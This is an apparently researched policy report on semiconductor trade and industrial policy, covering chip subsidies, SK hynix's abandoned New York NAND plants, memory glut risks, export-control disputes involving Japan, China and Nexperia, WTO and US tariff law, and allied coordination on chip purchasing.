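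*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024), by Pinelopi Goldberg, Réka Juhász and colleagues, is the broadest recent study. They used software to identify subsidies in government policy documents, and an economic model of the foundry business to estimate how much foundries learn from production. They found less learning than most people assume, and large benefits across borders. Designers such as Nvidia carry knowledge between foundries, equipment makers sell improved machines to everyone, and buyers in other countries get cheaper chips. China's support was large but not unusual for the size of its market.

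These benefits depend on companies being free to share technology, and export controls are meant to stop some of that sharing. An American subsidy may therefore help South Korean and Taiwanese makers much more than Chinese ones. Goldberg and her colleagues' estimates of learning were preliminary, and they left the effects of a subsidy race between governments for later work. Their model is of foundries, so it offers little evidence about memory.

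A 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper examined hiring at American chip companies. The Congressional Research Service reports that companies began hiring in expectation of subsidies as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an early version of the CHIPS Act. Studies that measure the Act's effects only from August 2022 will therefore miss some of them. The early hiring does not show how many fabs companies would have built without subsidies, because companies that planned to build anyway would also have hired early.

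According to the research, a subsidy has one clear advantage over a tariff, which is that it supports local production without raising chip prices. Suppose a country buys 100 chips at $100 each and wants to make 10 of them at home, where each costs $25 more. A 25 per cent tariff raises the price of all 100, so buyers pay $2,500 extra. The government collects $2,250 of that on the imports, but the higher price also leads buyers to purchase less. A subsidy costs taxpayers $250 and doesn't change the price. A government that wants local fabs and cheap chips should prefer the subsidy. A tariff suits a government that also wants to reduce purchases or raise revenue.

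### Solidigm's New York plants

In late 2026 the US aim of building fabs at home came into direct conflict with its aim of denying equipment to China. SK hynix agreed in 2020 to buy Intel's NAND plant in the Chinese city of Dalian for $9 billion, and it runs the business through a California subsidiary, Solidigm. SK hynix took control shortly before the US introduced equipment controls in 2022. According to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, the US government at first exempted foreign-owned fabs in China, and in 2023 it gave SK hynix what amounted to an indefinite waiver.

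The Commerce Department later called such permissions a "Biden-era loophole". The annual licences that replaced them for 2026 limit the quantity of equipment and do not allow a company to expand a plant or upgrade its technology.

Solidigm wanted to build two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion, with a possible total of $100 billion. It would build them only if it was allowed to expand in Dalian, where it had an empty clean room, and it argued that the extra revenue would help pay for the New York plants. In late August its executives met Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, and officials seemed eager to find a solution, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), which carried Reuters' account. Over the next two months, Solidigm met the Commerce Department nearly ten times and repeatedly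 redrafted its applications.

SK hynix said it was only installing machines in a building it already had, and the dispute was over whether that counted as expansion. Kessler told the company in late October that the United States did not want more American tools in China for upgrades or added capacity. The Commerce Department never formally refused. The Treasury would also have had to waive its restrictions on American-linked investment in China, and said it would wait for the Commerce Department.

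Solidigm was running out of time because the 35 per cent tax credit covers only fabs whose construction begins before 31 December 2026. On $45 billion of investment, the credit could be worth almost $16 billion, so a licence in the spring would have been worth much less to the company than one in the autumn.

On 3 December Solidigm told New York officials that it was withdrawing, and it gave up its option to lease the land. China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026) reports that Anthony Picente, the executive of the county where the plants would have been built, cited the missing licences and the expiring tax credit at a press conference. A spokesperson for Governor Kathy Hochul blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path". Solidigm said it was still considering sites around the world.

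The licences were probably not the only reason. One person familiar with the decision told Reuters that the weaker NAND market had contributed (*SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say*, 2026). In October SK hynix had also suspended a plan to raise money by listing Solidigm on the US stock market, after South Korean authorities worried that the listing could harm SK hynix's shareholders. But SK hynix was earning record profits and had just promised to return $75 billion to its shareholders, so it could have paid for the New York factory without Dalian. The company may have tied the two together because Washington wanted the American plants badly enough to bargain.

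Kessler had reasons to hold firm. Machines in Dalian would stay in China even if the New York project later stalled, and Samsung could have asked for the same terms for its NAND plant in Xi'an. The department could have reduced the first risk, but not the second, by releasing the machines in stages as construction in New York advanced, the way it pays CHIPS grants.

Neither Dalian nor New York will now add NAND capacity. Dalian could have added it first because its clean room was ready, while the New York plants would have opened in the 2030s. The refusal kept some advanced tools out of China, but the United States lost the largest NAND investment planned there. Lee quotes an industry official who said that Washington was pursuing both goals at once and squeezing South Korean chipmakers between them. SK hynix's Indiana plant, where construction began in August, is unaffected, but it will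 not make NAND.

### If AI demand slows

Solidigm's second thoughts about NAND show how quickly a shortage can ease. NAND prices fell across all product lines in November after rising since late 2025, and TrendForce now expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. It attributes the change to weak sales of consumer electronics and large order cuts by Chinese cloud companies. DRAM prices are still rising, but DRAM makers have also seen shortage turn to surplus before. At the start of 2023, they and their customers held 31 weeks of stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, and Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won ($11 billion) that year.

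The table shows what could happen to DRAM prices if new fabs increased world capacity by 40 per cent by 2030. Demand growth is how much more buyers would purchase if prices stayed at their 2026 level.

| Growth in demand by 2030 | Price change if buyers' elasticity is 0.5 | Price change if it is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | None |
| 20% | −27% | −54% |
| None | −49% | −81% |

Prices roughly quadrupled in the year to autumn 2026. A fall of 49 per cent would leave them at about twice their earlier level, and most fabs would still make money. A fall of 81 per cent would take them about a quarter below that level. Gluts and shortages are both worse when buyers respond less to price.

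TechInsights argues in *The Chip Insider® AI semiconductors HBM Memory market* that memory is becoming less cyclical because makers design most HBM for particular customers and agree sales in advance. But makers can move wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM. If a fifth of DRAM wafers went to HBM and AI companies cut their HBM orders by half, the freed wafers would add about 12 per cent to the supply of ordinary DRAM. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, its price would fall by about a fifth.

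Makers have expanded cautiously, partly because they know this history. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Tom's Hardware in January 2026 that "everybody's very concerned about overcapacity". Government support weakens that caution. The American tax credit gives every company the same deadline to start building, so plants that might have opened over many years may open close together. The Chinese government has shown that it will support memory makers through long periods of losses, and those makers could keep producing in a slump while Micron and the South Korean companies cut output.

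The risk differs by type of chip. China's recent fabs make many older kinds of logic chip, and foreign governments fear a flood of cheap exports. The studies compared in CSIS's *China's Mature Semiconductor Overcapacity* gave mixed evidence of a glut. Rhodium Group, a research firm, found that Chinese companies led the world in investment in the important range of 20 to 40 nanometres. But TechInsights estimated that China made only about 12 per cent of the chips it used in 2023. New Chinese fabs can therefore replace imports for years before they need to export, though foreign makers would still lose sales in China.

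Taxpayers could lose money if a subsidised fab closes, but closure is less likely than one might expect from the cost figures. Once a company has paid for a fab, it keeps running it as long as the chips sell for more than the cost of materials, power and staff. A new American fab with finer circuits would spend less on these per gigabyte than an old Asian one, so the old one would probably close first. The fab's owner may still fail, as Elpida did in Japan. The government put 30 billion yen into the DRAM maker in 2009, and it went bankrupt three years later. The American company Micron bought Elpida in 2013 and still makes DRAM in its Hiroshima fab, so the factory stayed open under foreign ownership.

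A glut would make AI hardware cheaper for all buyers. A government that subsidised fabs as insurance against a blockade would still have its fabs, but it would also have helped to lower prices for buyers in countries it was trying to restrain.

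## Retaliation, trade law and joint action

When a government taxes, licenses or subsidises chips, it affects other countries. Their governments can respond in many ways, because every fab needs machines, chemicals and metals that come from only a few places. Since 2019 Japan, China and the Netherlands have each interfered with the supply of such goods, with very different effects on production.

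### Japan's chemicals and South Korea's fabs

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced the stricter export licensing that set off a brief jump in DRAM prices. According to EY (2019), it took effect on 4 July and covered three chemicals: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits on them; and fluorinated polyimide, which goes into displays. Japanese exporters, who had been able to cover many shipments with one licence, now needed one for each contract.

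Japan said South Korea had handled sensitive goods carelessly. Japanese and Korean media mostly saw the step as retaliation for South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers. On 28 August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of preferred destinations.

According to The Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan's wartime history*, South Korea imported only $144 million of the three chemicals from Japan in the first five months of 2019, including 92 per cent of its photoresist. Over the whole year, it exported about $94 billion of chips.

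A month after Japan tightened controls on exports of three chemicals to South Korea, The Japan News' *South Korean firms suddenly scrambling* (2019) reported no noticeable effect on production in either country, though South Korean companies were building up stocks and looking for other suppliers. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, estimate that the controls cut Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea by 96.8 per cent, but they found no such fall for the other two chemicals. Japan's hold on supply was strongest for photoresist, and in December 2019 it allowed three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales.

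South Korean companies bought more hydrogen fluoride from the United States and Taiwan, and more photoresist from Belgium. Makioka and Zhang suggest that some of the hydrogen fluoride may have been Japanese and reached South Korea through the United States. Some of the photoresist may also have come from a Japanese company, JSR, which makes it in Belgium. The South Korean government announced 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) over seven years for local production of these chemicals and other strategic goods, and South Korean output of all three chemicals rose.

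Makioka and Zhang also found that South Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and Germany fell by more than half, which they link to the missing chemicals. The memory slump of 2019 may explain much of the fall, since Samsung and SK hynix were cutting their spending on fabs anyway. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023. They had alarmed South Korean chipmakers and cost them some money, and had left Japan's hydrogen fluoride producers with new competitors.

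### China's gallium, germanium and rare earths

China produces about 98 per cent of the world's newly refined gallium, a metal used in power and radio chips, and most of the world's germanium, which goes into optical fibre and infrared lenses. In August 2023 it began to require export licences for both. In December 2024, a day after the US government restricted HBM sales to China, China banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

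American companies paid more for the metals but did not run out. The price of germanium outside China roughly doubled between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. Traders sent metal through other countries. Reuters reported that the United States imported about as much antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico in the five months after the ban as in the previous three years combined.

The ban cost China very little. The United States uses around 20 tonnes of gallium a year, worth a few million dollars before the controls. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete ban on gallium and germanium exports could reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion.

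China's rare-earth controls stopped some car factories. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including some needed to make strong magnets. In May its magnet exports were 74 per cent lower than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan. Exports recovered over the summer because Beijing issued more licences, not because carmakers had found other magnets.

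In October 2025 China went further with a rule modelled on the American foreign direct product rule. It extended the controls to goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths and required case-by-case review of sales for use in making chips at 14 nanometres and below. That would have given Chinese officials a say over supplies to TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix.

Beijing suspended the October rule a few weeks later, after Presidents Xi and Trump met. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Beijing has also suspended its ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States until 27 January, though American military users still cannot buy them (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). These short extensions let Beijing threaten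 to restore the controls while it negotiates a longer trade deal with Washington.

If the controls returned, they would probably delay new fabs before they affected existing ones. Memory chips and accelerators consist mainly of silicon, but the machines that make them contain rare-earth magnets. A fab that already has its machines could keep running for some time on spare parts.

Building a new source of supply takes much longer than finding another trader. After China interrupted rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, the Japanese government and a trading house put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company. Japan still bought more than half of its rare earths from China a decade later.

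### Nexperia

The Dutch company Nexperia, which the Chinese group Wingtech bought between 2018 and 2020, makes simple transistors and diodes. Most cost a few cents, and carmakers use hundreds of them in each vehicle. Nexperia makes its wafers mainly in Hamburg and Manchester. Before the dispute, about 70 per cent of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, China, that cuts up the wafers and packages the chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

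In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law, the Goods Availability Act, to give itself a veto over the company's major decisions, saying it feared that production and knowledge would leave Europe. The table shows what followed. Its information on the Dutch and court measures comes from Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

| Date | Dutch side | Chinese side |
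|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | An Amsterdam court suspends Wingtech's controlling owner as a Nexperia director and puts Wingtech's votes under independent control; Nexperia stops sending wafers to Dongguan | The commerce ministry bans exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants |
| November 2025 | The government suspends its order | The ministry allows exports for civilian use |
| May 2026 | – | Wingtech sues Nexperia in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) |
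| August 2026 | – | Wingtech announces that the Dongguan court has frozen 2.1 billion yuan of Nexperia and related assets |
| November 2026 | The Amsterdam court orders Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million | Wingtech says it will appeal |

Carmakers suffered first, though they had no part in the dispute. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico in late October 2025 and cut output in the United States and Canada. It blamed the shortage for 150 billion yen (about $1 billion) of that year's cut to its profit forecast. Carmakers could not quickly switch to similar parts because their approval tests take a long time.

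China's decision to allow exports ended the worst of the shortage within weeks, but the two halves of Nexperia still do not supply each other, so the Chinese half needed a new source of wafers and the Dutch half needed a new source of packaging. Nexperia China's head told Yicai that the unit brought in larger wafers from Chinese manufacturers and reached "risk production", meaning trial output before full approval, in July and August 2026. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, calls this mass production. Both accounts come from the company. Even by the more cautious one, the Chinese half found a substitute for European wafers in less than a year, using older technology that Chinese fabs already had.

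Wingtech lost 623 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, after a profit of 1.5 billion a year earlier. In July the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed to encourage the companies to settle the dispute themselves, according to China's commerce ministry (Wang (2026), in *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*). The Dutch government had legal authority over Nexperia's head office, but Nexperia's largest packaging plant was in China. Other governments that try to direct chip supply through a company's headquarters could face the same problem.

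### World trade rules

Most of the measures in these disputes, and many American ones, conflict with the basic rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XI of its main treaty on goods, the GATT, generally forbids quotas and bans on imports and exports. Governments also promise not to raise tariffs above agreed limits. For chips, computers and servers, the limit is zero for the United States, the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, China and the other members of the Information Technology Agreement of 1996.

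Governments defend their chip measures with the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT. It lets a WTO member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security, in cases that include war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each government decides for itself when this applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, ruling that panels can check whether an emergency exists, though it accepted Russia's defence of its restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. In December 2022 other panels found no such emergency and rejected the US defence of President Trump's 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs.

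The United States kept the tariffs in place and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019 because Washington blocks new appointments. An appeal therefore stops a ruling from becoming binding. China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022 but has not obtained a ruling.

The WTO dispute system worked better before 2019. The United States, the EU and Japan challenged China's export quotas on rare earths in 2012 and won in 2014, and China removed the quotas at the start of 2015. Even then, buyers short of rare earths had to wait almost three years. South Korea's case against Japan's chemical licensing never reached a hearing, and Seoul dropped it in 2023 as part of the settlement. In 2026, retaliation by other governments constrains chip policy more than any WTO panel ruling could.

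### What American courts let a president do

American law constrains a president more directly. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ended the tariffs President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Act lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, but the justices held by six votes to three that this does not include the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress (Paul Weiss, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*).

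Trump replaced them with a 10 per cent tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows temporary tariffs to deal with balance-of-payments problems. On 7 May the Court of International Trade ruled that the president had not shown the kind of deficit the law requires (Thompson Coburn's *Court of International Trade Determines Section 122 Tariffs are Unlawful* (2026)). But its order protected only the importers who had sued, and the appeals court then suspended it, according to Cooley's *Trade Court Rejects Section 122 Tariffs, Appeal Pending* (2026). In June the appeals court let the government keep collecting the tariff (ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026)). Section 122 tariffs expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them, so the administration needed another legal basis by late July.

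The Trump administration turned to Section 301 and the forced-labour duties of 10 or 12.5 per cent on goods from 60 trading partners. Small businesses sued again in July, according to Axios' *Small businesses launch new Trump tariff challenge* (2026), and 25 states followed in August. The states argue that the administration used forced labour as a pretext to continue tariffs it had lost the right to impose, according to Construction Dive.

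The January duty on AI accelerators has a firmer legal basis because it rests on Section 232 and a Commerce Department investigation. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that this law lets a president charge fees on imports, and in 2023 the appeals court upheld Trump's extension of his steel tariff to products made of steel. A tariff on servers that contain chips would rely on similar reasoning. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Presidential Authority to Impose Import Tariffs* notes that the appeals court has upheld presidents' actions under these laws unless a president clearly misread the law. It adds that some lawyers now question this deference because the Supreme Court has become less willing to accept the government's reading of its own powers.

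Court cases also take too long to protect a chip buyer from a sudden tariff. The emergency tariffs began in February 2025 and lasted a year. In November 2026, importers were still asking the trade court to order a refund of all the money, according to Law360's *Importers Sharpen Class Definition In Tariff Refund Suit*. A large cloud company can wait that long for a refund, but a small electronics importer may have to borrow in the meantime.

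### How the Netherlands and Japan joined the equipment controls

Governments sometimes act together on chips. The best example is their restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. In 2019, under pressure from the first Trump administration, the Dutch government declined to let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. The United States acted alone when it restricted American equipment in October 2022, and American toolmakers complained that foreign rivals could take their Chinese customers.

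The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment exports in January 2023, after President Biden met the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers in Washington. They published no joint text, and each changed its own rules. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as the target. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list from 23 July. The Netherlands required licences for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV, from 1 September.

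Chinese fabs used the eleven months between the American and Dutch rules to buy as many chipmaking machines as they could. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. Part of the increase came from old orders that ASML could fill only when other customers postponed theirs.

Washington could also threaten to apply its foreign direct product rule to Dutch and Japanese machines that contained American technology. When it extended the rule to more equipment in December 2024, it rewarded countries with similar controls of their own, including the Netherlands and Japan, by exempting them. Companies there could then deal with their own governments instead of the Commerce Department.

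The agreement still leaves gaps. The House Select Committee argues in a report on China's AI industry that the United States and its allies hold the key "chokepoints" but have not fully used them. In 2026 its chairman, John Moolenaar, and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked for wider restrictions on equipment, according to India Weekly. In their letter, they object that American officials must notify and coordinate with Chinese authorities before inspecting a fab, which makes it hard to check who uses a machine. They also ask allies to match the rules, because sales otherwise move to the country with the weakest rules (IBS Electronics' *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Close Export Control on Chipmaking Tools*).

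### Groupings on chip supply

Several groups of governments discuss chips, but their members have promised each other little.

| Grouping | Members | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | 42 countries, including Russia | Agrees by consensus which sensitive goods members should control |
| "Chip 4", since 2022 | United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Talks between officials about supply disruptions |
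| Indo-Pacific supply chain agreement, since 2024 | 14 countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and India | Emergency contacts when a member runs short |
| G7 semiconductor contact group, since 2024 | G7 countries and the EU | Exchange of information |
| Pax Silica, since December 2025 | Led by the United States; includes Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and India | Investment and security in the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres |

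Russia can block new controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is one reason the United States negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan directly. None of these groups requires members to share chips in a shortage or to buy fewer of them.

Oil importers made a stronger promise in 1974, when they founded the International Energy Agency. Its members must hold stocks equal to 90 days of net oil imports. If supply falls by 7 per cent, they must cut their consumption by the same percentage and share what is left. They have released stocks together several times but have never used the full sharing system. Chip buyers would find such a promise harder to keep, because they cannot store most chips for long and their needs differ more.

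In July 2026, the American lawmakers Moolenaar and George Whitesides asked Washington to work with South Korea, Japan and the EU to keep CXMT and YMTC from using the shortage to enter allied supply chains, according to the House Select Committee on China. They also proposed American restrictions on the two companies. They argued that Chinese sales would take revenue that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron need to build fabs.

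In the short run, the allies would lose little from such a boycott, because CXMT can sell its entire output in China. The boycott would be harder to maintain once CXMT has more to sell than Chinese buyers want, because it could then offer a discount to any European or Japanese company that broke it.

South Korea's chipmakers would gain from the loss of a competitor, but SK hynix's fab in Wuxi would be an obvious target for Chinese retaliation. China might also limit its own sales. Hamamoto (2026) cites a July Financial Times report that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on AI models and chips.

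### Why buyers find it harder to act together

If countries agree to buy fewer chips, other buyers can take the spare chips at once. Equipment controls largely avoid this weakness, because a country that wants to sell the machines ASML withholds must first learn to make them, which takes many years.

Suppose two groups of countries buy all the world's accelerators, and each considers buying 10 fewer. A group loses 4 points by going without them. If the world makes 10 fewer accelerators, each group gains 3 points, for example because both fear that AI is developing too fast. If only one group cuts its purchases, the other buys the 10 spare accelerators, which are worth 3 points to it, and world output stays the same.

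| | B limits purchases | B keeps buying |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits purchases** | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 4, B gains 3 |
| **A keeps buying** | A gains 3, B loses 4 | No change |

If both limit their purchases, the world makes 20 fewer chips, and each group gains 6 points and loses 4, for a net gain of 2. But A does better by buying, whatever B does. It gains 3 points instead of 2 if B limits its purchases, and avoids losing 4 if B does not. B is in the same position, so both keep buying, though both would be better off if neither did.

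The agreement holds if a group that leaves loses more than the 1 point it gains by leaving. Suppose the members delayed shipments of chipmaking machines to a group that left, and it lost 2 points as a result. It would then get 1 point, compared with 2 if it had stayed. However, neither group would want to limit its purchases first, because a group that does so alone still loses 4 points. Both groups would have to commit themselves and then start their limits on the same day.

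The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after enough large consuming countries had ratified it. Members then restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members. The economist William Nordhaus found in *Climate Clubs* (2015) that small tariffs on non-members could hold together a large group of countries that limited their carbon emissions, while groups without penalties stayed small. An agreement on chips would also need a way to count purchases, including those a company makes through a foreign subsidiary.

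### Which countries would be enough

Demand for accelerators is concentrated among very few buyers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI clusters it had recorded, and China about 15 per cent. The table shows the leakage calculated from these shares, again assuming an elasticity of 0.5 for other buyers.

| Who limits purchases | Leakage in a shortage | Leakage over several years |
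|---|---|---|
| United States | 81% | 11% |
| United States and China | 63% | 5% |

China's participation matters less for leakage than for whether the United States would agree to a limit at all. American licences and Beijing's import policy already restrict China's purchases, so many of the chips that American companies gave up would go to Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia. But an American president could hardly defend a limit that left China free to catch up, and Chinese fabs could supply part of China's demand even if TSMC sold no chips there. Epoch's data covered only part of the world's clusters, and the shares are based on where computers were located, not who owned them.

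A smaller group could achieve more by limiting output as well as purchases. Prest showed that equal cuts in supply and demand prevent leakage, and the United States, Taiwan and South Korea could make such cuts for accelerators without other countries. Officials could check the output of a few dozen fabs much more easily than the purchases of thousands of companies.

The South Korean and Taiwanese governments would want compensation. If makers produced 6 per cent less DRAM and the price did not change, they would lose about $46 billion a year in sales, based on the third quarter's rate. They would save little by producing less, because they have already paid for the fabs. American buyers would spend less on chips and could in principle cover the makers' losses, but Congress would have to approve paying foreign companies not to produce.

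### What middle-sized buyers can do

The European Union, Japan, India and the United Kingdom buy too few accelerators to change world demand, but they can improve their own supply.

Joint purchasing would work fastest. The EU bought Covid-19 vaccines for its 27 members together, which kept them from bidding against each other. A similar pool could buy memory for carmakers. If European plants build 12 million cars a year with 16 gigabytes of DRAM each, they need about 190 million gigabytes a year, or 0.4 per cent of world output, which would cost $2.9 billion at the third quarter's average price. A pool that promised to buy this amount every year for five years, even if prices fell, would offer memory makers some protection against the next slump. In return, it could ask for guaranteed deliveries now.

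European competition law complicates joint purchasing by the carmakers. The European Commission's guidelines treat joint purchasing as unlikely to harm competition when the members' combined share is no more than 15 per cent in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. The carmakers together have far more than 15 per cent of European car sales, so the Commission would have to run the scheme or assure the companies that it was legal. Larger pools would also lose their advantage if every region formed one, since they would then compete for the same memory.

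Subsidies have brought these governments mixed results, and those for memory will mostly add supply after the current shortage. The EU wanted a 20 per cent share of world chip production by 2030, but its auditors forecast in 2025 that it would reach 11.7 per cent. Intel cancelled a German plant that year despite an offer of nearly €10 billion. Japan has done more for memory, offering Micron up to 500 billion yen (more than $3 billion) for HBM production in Hiroshima that should start around 2028.

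India's central and state governments are paying about 70 per cent of the cost of a $2.75 billion Micron plant in Gujarat. The plant tests and packages chips, so India will still depend on wafers from abroad. The United Kingdom's £1 billion over ten years would cover less than a tenth of the cost of one memory fab, and the government has sensibly concentrated on research and design.

A subsidy can also come with a claim on the output. Under the European Chips Act, the Commission can require plants that received special status to put essential orders first during a declared crisis. But the EU has almost no DRAM production to use this power on.

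The Netherlands and Japan also control inputs that every advanced fab needs. They could bargain with them, for example by offering quick export licences for machines in return for a promise of memory for their own industries. Refusing to export during a shortage would be a mistake, because a fab without machines produces no memory for anyone. South Korea's search for alternatives to Japanese chemicals after Japan tightened export controls in 2019 also suggests that a supplier weakens its position by withholding supplies. These inputs are most useful as protection, since Seoul has good reason not to cut off memory to a country whose photoresist its fabs need every day.

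India and the United Kingdom have no comparable input. The British company Arm designs the processor architecture that Nvidia's newest CPUs use, but Arm's main owner is Japan's SoftBank, and Arm's customers already hold licences. Both countries would gain more from joining a European or Japanese purchasing pool than from trying to withhold anything.
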